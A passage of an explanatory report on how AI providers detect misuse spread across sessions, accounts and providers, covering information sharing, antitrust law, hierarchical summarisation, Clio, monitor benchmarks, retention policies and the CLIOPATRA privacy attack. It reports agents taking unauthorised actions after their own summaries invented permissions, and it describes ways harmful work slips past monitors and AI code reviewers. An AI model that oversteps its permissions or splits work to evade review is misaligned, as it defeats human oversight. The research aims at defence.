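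This limits what can be concluded from the false-positive rates. Under the test policy, refusing the thirty students would count as a success. The harmless sessions came mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks, so the monitor mostly had to separate security exercises from other work. A provider that allows such exercises has a harder problem, because it must distinguish practice servers from real victims' servers. A fairer test would run the same monitor on sessions from classes, authorised testing teams and administrators responding to a new flaw, and report how often it refused each group.

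The method may also miss campaigns whose parts have little in common. Brown and colleagues say it helps when the parts leave enough related evidence, but it could easily put searching for a company's servers and sorting its stolen documents in different clusters. It might also miss a click farm, where the activity is too similar. Two hundred accounts clicking on the same advertisements would form an obvious cluster, but each click would score close to zero and the system would discard duplicates, so the cluster might never reach the threshold. A simple count of accounts per advertisement would probably work better here.

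### What providers share with one another

Jones and colleagues showed that someone can also misuse AI by splitting a task between models from different providers, even if each model is safe on its own. The providers would have to share information to detect this.

AI companies share information about misuse mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as the people behind attacks and the technical traces they leave; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.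 Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including profiling attackers and improving systems that detect misuse.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. This material helps each company judge its own traffic. The update doesn't report how many accounts members have linked, or whether they have reconstructed a task divided between them.

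The agreement may not suit that purpose, because it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. On a literal reading, a paying customer who uses two providers to run a fraud does neither. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the right teams receive information they can act on. Providers also share some useful information case by case, such as the tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to the fake grassroots campaign in Kenya.

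Detecting divided work would require more detailed information about users. Just Security's August 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites four kinds that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing to stop model copying. The table shows how each might help link accounts at different companies.

| Shared information | What it could link | Weakness |
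|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as contact or payment details | Accounts opened with the same details | A misuser may use different details at each company |
| Network origins | Accounts that connect from the same place | Offices and privacy services put many honest people behind one address |
| Behavioural patterns | Accounts with similar timing or methods | Honest automated tools can behave alike |
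| Hashed prompts | Identical requests | Different parts of a task have different wording |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to find identical requests without showing each other the text, but changing one letter changes the hash. Hashes would therefore help find one request repeated across companies, but would do almost nothing to connect the different parts of a divided task. Embeddings could match reworded requests, but they reveal more about what users wrote and would also miss parts about different subjects. Account and network details look more promising for divided tasks, because each company could use a match to decide which of its own records to examine.

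Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly marks a security researcher as a threat and five others restrict the researcher's accounts in response, the first company may take their decisions as confirmation. Six companies would then appear to agree because of one error. A shared warning should therefore state its evidence and which company observed it.

### Model copying and competition law

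In adversarial distillation, a competitor trains a model on another company's outputs, against that company's terms. Each request may look ordinary, so the evidence is the number of accounts and the pattern of their requests. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) cites public reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions.

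Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The cooperation seems to have been more cautious than the headline suggests. According to Just Security, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Concerns about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

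Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law does much to limit sharing between AI companies. Some sharing is presumably legal already, but a company's lawyers have to examine the facts of each case, which takes time that researchers often don't have. In late 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A 2015 law protects the sharing of cybersecurity information but does not cover the newer risks from AI. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls. The Just Security article isn't neutral, since its writers helped to shape a bill on the subject, and it concedes that rivalry between the companies may also limit cooperation.

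U.S. senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced that bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information in good faith and only to address listed AI security risks. A company that receives information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. In court, the companies would have to prove that they met these conditions. The bill would not allow them to exchange prices or divide up a market.

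The listed risks include weapons, offensive hacking, attacks on critical infrastructure, and theft or misuse of AI by certain foreign states. The bill would cover much of the espionage campaign, but probably not the dating fraud or the advertising agency's fake news sites. It also leaves privacy law unchanged, so a company would still need a lawful reason to share payment details or network addresses.

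*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Also in September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a private lawsuit that accuses four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit concerns a different kind of cooperation, but it shows why guidance from government agencies might not reassure company lawyers, since customers can still sue even if the agencies promise not to.

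Even with clearer law, the records would have gaps. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members of the Forum, although the Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. If a misuser ran part of a task on an open-weight model at home, the companies would also have no record of that part and would have to recognise the task from the rest.

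## Summaries and whole-project review for human overseers

Even after a provider links a user's sessions, or several accounts, it has far more text than its staff can read. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 950,000 hours, the work of roughly a thousand full-time reviewers over those six months.

### How hierarchical summarisation works

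Anthropic developed a way to condense users' activity for its reviewers when it released computer use. Sumers and colleagues call it hierarchical summarisation, because a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries.

1. A model reads one prompt and Claude's response, which together can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
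2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes an account of how that user uses Claude. It describes possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions.
3. If the level is high enough, a person reads the account. A reviewer who agrees that it suggests a violation then opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's prompts.

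If 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens are each summarized in 300 tokens, the record shrinks from 30 million tokens to 90,000, which fits in a single context window. The summaries also keep information that a score discards. For example, a few hundred summaries from a click farm could show that the user does nothing except click on advertisements.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of computer use with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. These are good results, but at that accuracy rate, an overview based on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough.

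Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the harm levels but did not publish the figures. Recall would be hard to interpret anyway, because reviewers started from the summary of overall use and had no reason to open the originals if that summary left out the harm.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful use it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues don't report catching a click farm, and they don't say how many of their cases the ordinary classifiers had missed. The argument that summaries can reveal harm not visible in single interactions is convincing, but it rests more on the system's design than on published cases.

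Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) listed two uses for the method, monitoring computer use and monitoring potentially harmful cyber activity. Anthropic said the method helped to find account-level problems, such as automated influence operations. That description is more than a year old and may not match the company's current practice.

### Clio, the earlier method

Anthropic already had a tool, described in *Clio* (2024), for finding patterns across many users. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio analyses conversations in batches, whereas the monitor in the previous section groups requests as they arrive.

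In one group that Clio found, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. They also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups, so a person has to confirm that the accounts are connected.

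Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. Staff looked for groups of conversations that the classifiers often flagged but that another model rated as harmless. These included people improving their CVs, programmers asking questions related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how well their characters fight. Reviewers who saw these flags one at a time might have dismissed each as an isolated error and not noticed that the classifier needed fixing.

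### An independent test of summaries

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarisation outside Anthropic. The researchers gave nine models 52 harmful jobs on an isolated computer, such as disabling its firewall. In four other setups, a monitor model judged each step as the agent worked. A job counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any step.

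On average, the monitors detected 77% of the harmful jobs when they could read the user's instruction, the agent's reasoning and its commands. They detected about 65% on average when they could read only the commands, although that figure leaves out jobs that the agent refused immediately. Hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%, which is at most about seven of the 52 jobs. The paper shows this gain for one agent and two monitors.

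These figures measure recall, though Tian and colleagues call them accuracy. The monitors judged no harmless jobs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The summaries may have helped the monitors recognise harm, or may just have made them more likely to flag any job.

The test also provides little evidence about long histories, since each run contained one job and most took no more than ten steps. Anthropic designed the method for hundreds of interactions, where a summary could help a monitor much more.

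Two examples show that extra context can help or mislead a monitor. In the first, the user wanted an agent to secretly copy pictures so that someone could take them without permission. The monitor classified the copy commands as harmless when it saw only those, but identified their purpose when it also had the instruction and the agent's reasoning. In the second, the user wanted to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. The monitor flagged the bare commands, but with the extra context it classified them as a legitimate stress test.

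### What a summary can lose

Anthropic's raters checked whether each summary covered the important points of its own interaction. But in a task spread over many interactions, a detail may become important only later. For example, the summary "asks for a quote for electronic parts" would seem complete for one of the Moscow purchasing manager's emails to suppliers, even if it left out that the buyer was described as an unnamed research organisation. That omission matters only to someone who has also read the briefings about avoiding trade controls.

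A summary can also present a user's claim as fact. If a user says that a clinic has approved a security test, a careless summary might describe "an authorised test of a clinic's website". Nothing in that summary would show the model reading it that the permission was unverified.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured a similar error in the summaries that agents write for themselves when a long session no longer fits in their context window. Chu compared these summaries with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. AI readers confirmed that summaries from two open-weight models included unfounded permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% of cases, and unfounded restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%.

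False permissions seem to affect what an agent does next. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu made the first comparison after the fact, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These agents were not writing for a safety reviewer, but at an error rate of 1.3%, an account based on 300 summaries would contain about four false permissions.

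In hierarchical summarisation, reviewers can open the interactions that a summary cites and correct its mistakes. This works well for false alarms but not for missed harm, because reviewers don't open the original interactions when an account looks innocent. To find missed harm, they would have to read interactions from some accounts that the system rated harmless, and nearly all of those accounts belong to honest users.

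The time saved by reading summaries can still justify some errors. In the earlier example of one million sessions, reviewing the 10,079 flagged sessions took 840 hours at five minutes each. Reading a thirty-second summary of each would take 84 hours. If the summaries failed to show the harm in 5% of the harmful sessions, reviewers would miss 4 of the 80 that the monitor had flagged. They could use the time they saved to examine doubtful cases in full.

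### Reviewing the combined change to a project

Software reviewers can sometimes look at the finished product instead of a summary of the requests. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied 199 harmful changes to web applications, each split into three tickets (written work orders for a programmer). Each ticket looked like routine work, but together the three changes created a security flaw. The researchers attacked the running application to confirm that the flaw appeared only after the third change, so someone reviewing the first ticket alone could not have found a working attack.

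AI reviewers received the three changes combined and decided whether to approve them. The table gives the share of flawed changes that they approved.

| Reviewer | Combined change only | Combined change and the project's full code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5 | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| Average of ten reviewers | 24.8% | 16.4% |

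Access to the full code helped on average, but some reviewers hardly benefited. A much smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, did worse with access, approving 70.9% of the flawed changes instead of 59.8%. Steinberg and Gal think the extra code drew its attention away from the change. They did not test reviewers who saw one ticket at a time, so the study does not measure how much seeing the combined change helped.

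Changing the reviewers' instructions often made more difference than giving them the full code. The reviewers in the table were told to act as a senior engineer checking ordinary work. Steinberg and Gal also told five reviewers to try to write an attack instead, and these reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the flawed changes. Gemma approved 11.6%, down from 59.8%, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per review. In the benchmark of split tasks, a monitor's performance also depended heavily on the question it had to answer.

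With the new instructions, Gemma also rejected 4.6% of 608 changes that public software projects had accepted. If 1 change in 1,000 contained such a flaw, Gemma would raise about 52 false alarms for every flaw it caught. Steinberg and Gal did not measure false alarms for the other reviewers, or for Gemma with the ordinary instructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rejecting more changes of every kind.

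The test cases also favour the new instructions, because Steinberg and Gal selected them using reviewers with the ordinary instructions. A saboteur who prepared for the stricter review might get more changes through. Steinberg and Gal recommend combining reviewers from different companies and report that one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic together caught all 199 flaws. But that result conflicts with the paper's opening example, which got past all four of the OpenAI and Anthropic reviewers.

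Code review doesn't always require judging purpose, because a company should reject an exploitable change whether it came from a saboteur or a careless colleague. Deciding whether to investigate the person who wrote the tickets is harder, because honest teams also create flaws by combining changes that are safe on their own.

### Evidence about human reviewers

Neither MOSAIC-Bench nor Anthropic's tests of summaries compared people who saw part of a task with people who saw all of it. Steinberg and Gal did ask five programmers to read all three tickets for each of the 21 changes that AI reviewers had approved most often, and to flag any that looked suspicious. The programmers flagged nothing in at least 80% of their judgements.

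This suggests that seeing all the requests together may not be enough for a person to notice a problem. But the programmers did not see the resulting code, so the result does not show how well people review a whole project. They also did not judge any ordinary tickets, so it does not show how often they would suspect honest colleagues.

Human judgement is not always a good standard for measuring monitors. In Anthropic's test of approvals in Claude Code, paid testers blocked only 14% of dangerous commands. A better experiment would randomly assign reviewers to read one message, a summary or the full transcript from the same cases, including legitimate work that resembles misuse. Researchers would record how much misuse each group found, how many honest users it flagged and how long it took.

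Appeals give a rough idea of how often a second look changes a decision. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. This is not the false-positive rate, because the figures cover every kind of ban and the appeals amount to only 3.5% of the bans. Some honest users may not have appealed, and people who ran large numbers of fake accounts had little reason to.

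### What providers keep and who can read it

To review a whole task, a provider has to keep the earlier parts, but some business customers have agreements that it will keep none of their prompts or responses. Anthropic overrode such agreements for its most capable models in June 2026, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses from Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2, for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

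Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers could keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems check them for patterns of misuse. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data.

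OpenAI keeps logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, for up to 30 days by default. Eligible customers can ask it to leave their prompts and responses out of these logs. Its safety checks for these customers used to examine each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

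| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud platform | Automated systems by default; Anthropic logs access by people |
| Anthropic's alternative, with all options chosen | The customer's own cloud storage | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's own storage | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
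| OpenAI's private retention | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Automated systems; people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's safety retention | OpenAI's systems, for text that its classifiers flag | Automated systems and OpenAI's reviewers |

Customers can limit storage and human review, but automated checks still run under all of these arrangements. OpenAI can also move a customer to one of the last two arrangements for particular models. It uses safety retention only when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it tells the customer in advance. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

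### The case for and against wider review

Anthropic argues that it needs stored data to connect misuse across sessions and accounts, and to detect stolen accounts by changes in how they are used. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected its data retention policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

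The customers' objections are also reasonable. Some hold privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. These customers may have to tell their own clients about every company that stores such data. The customers' own staff often already have the training and clearance to review it.

Letting customers review their own alerts works well if the misuser is a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, but badly if the misuser is the customer. An alert about the French advertising agency's fake news sites, for example, would have gone to the agency. In its announcement, Anthropic does not explain how it would handle such a case.

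OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act against a customer without that customer's cooperation. But a severe alert for hacking could come from a security company or a criminal group, and OpenAI's staff could not read the text that might distinguish them. Customers can share records to support an appeal, though a dishonest customer could choose which ones to share.

Keeping data for only 30 days also leaves slow misuse partly hidden. If someone collected five parts of a harmful task 20 days apart, no 30-day period would contain more than two of them. A provider could keep short summaries for longer than the full text. This would reveal less about users than keeping the full text for the same time, but it would still create a lasting record of what they did. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries in its hierarchical method as to the original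 conversations.

That caution seems justified, because summaries can reveal private information even when designers try to remove it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, and almost every answer they extracted was correct. The share fell when Clio processed many more conversations. A model meant to catch privacy leaks missed major ones.

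Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a trial in which outside researchers studied Claude's users through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers saw only grouped results, and an audit by Imperial College London found that the privacy protections held. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who tamper with the data. They want formal privacy guarantees, which Clio's designers considered difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions.

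Such guarantees would not solve the problem for misuse investigations, because investigators need to know which accounts are involved. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that staff can trace results to accounts. Users' privacy then depends mainly on how few people have access and how well Anthropic controls their use of it.
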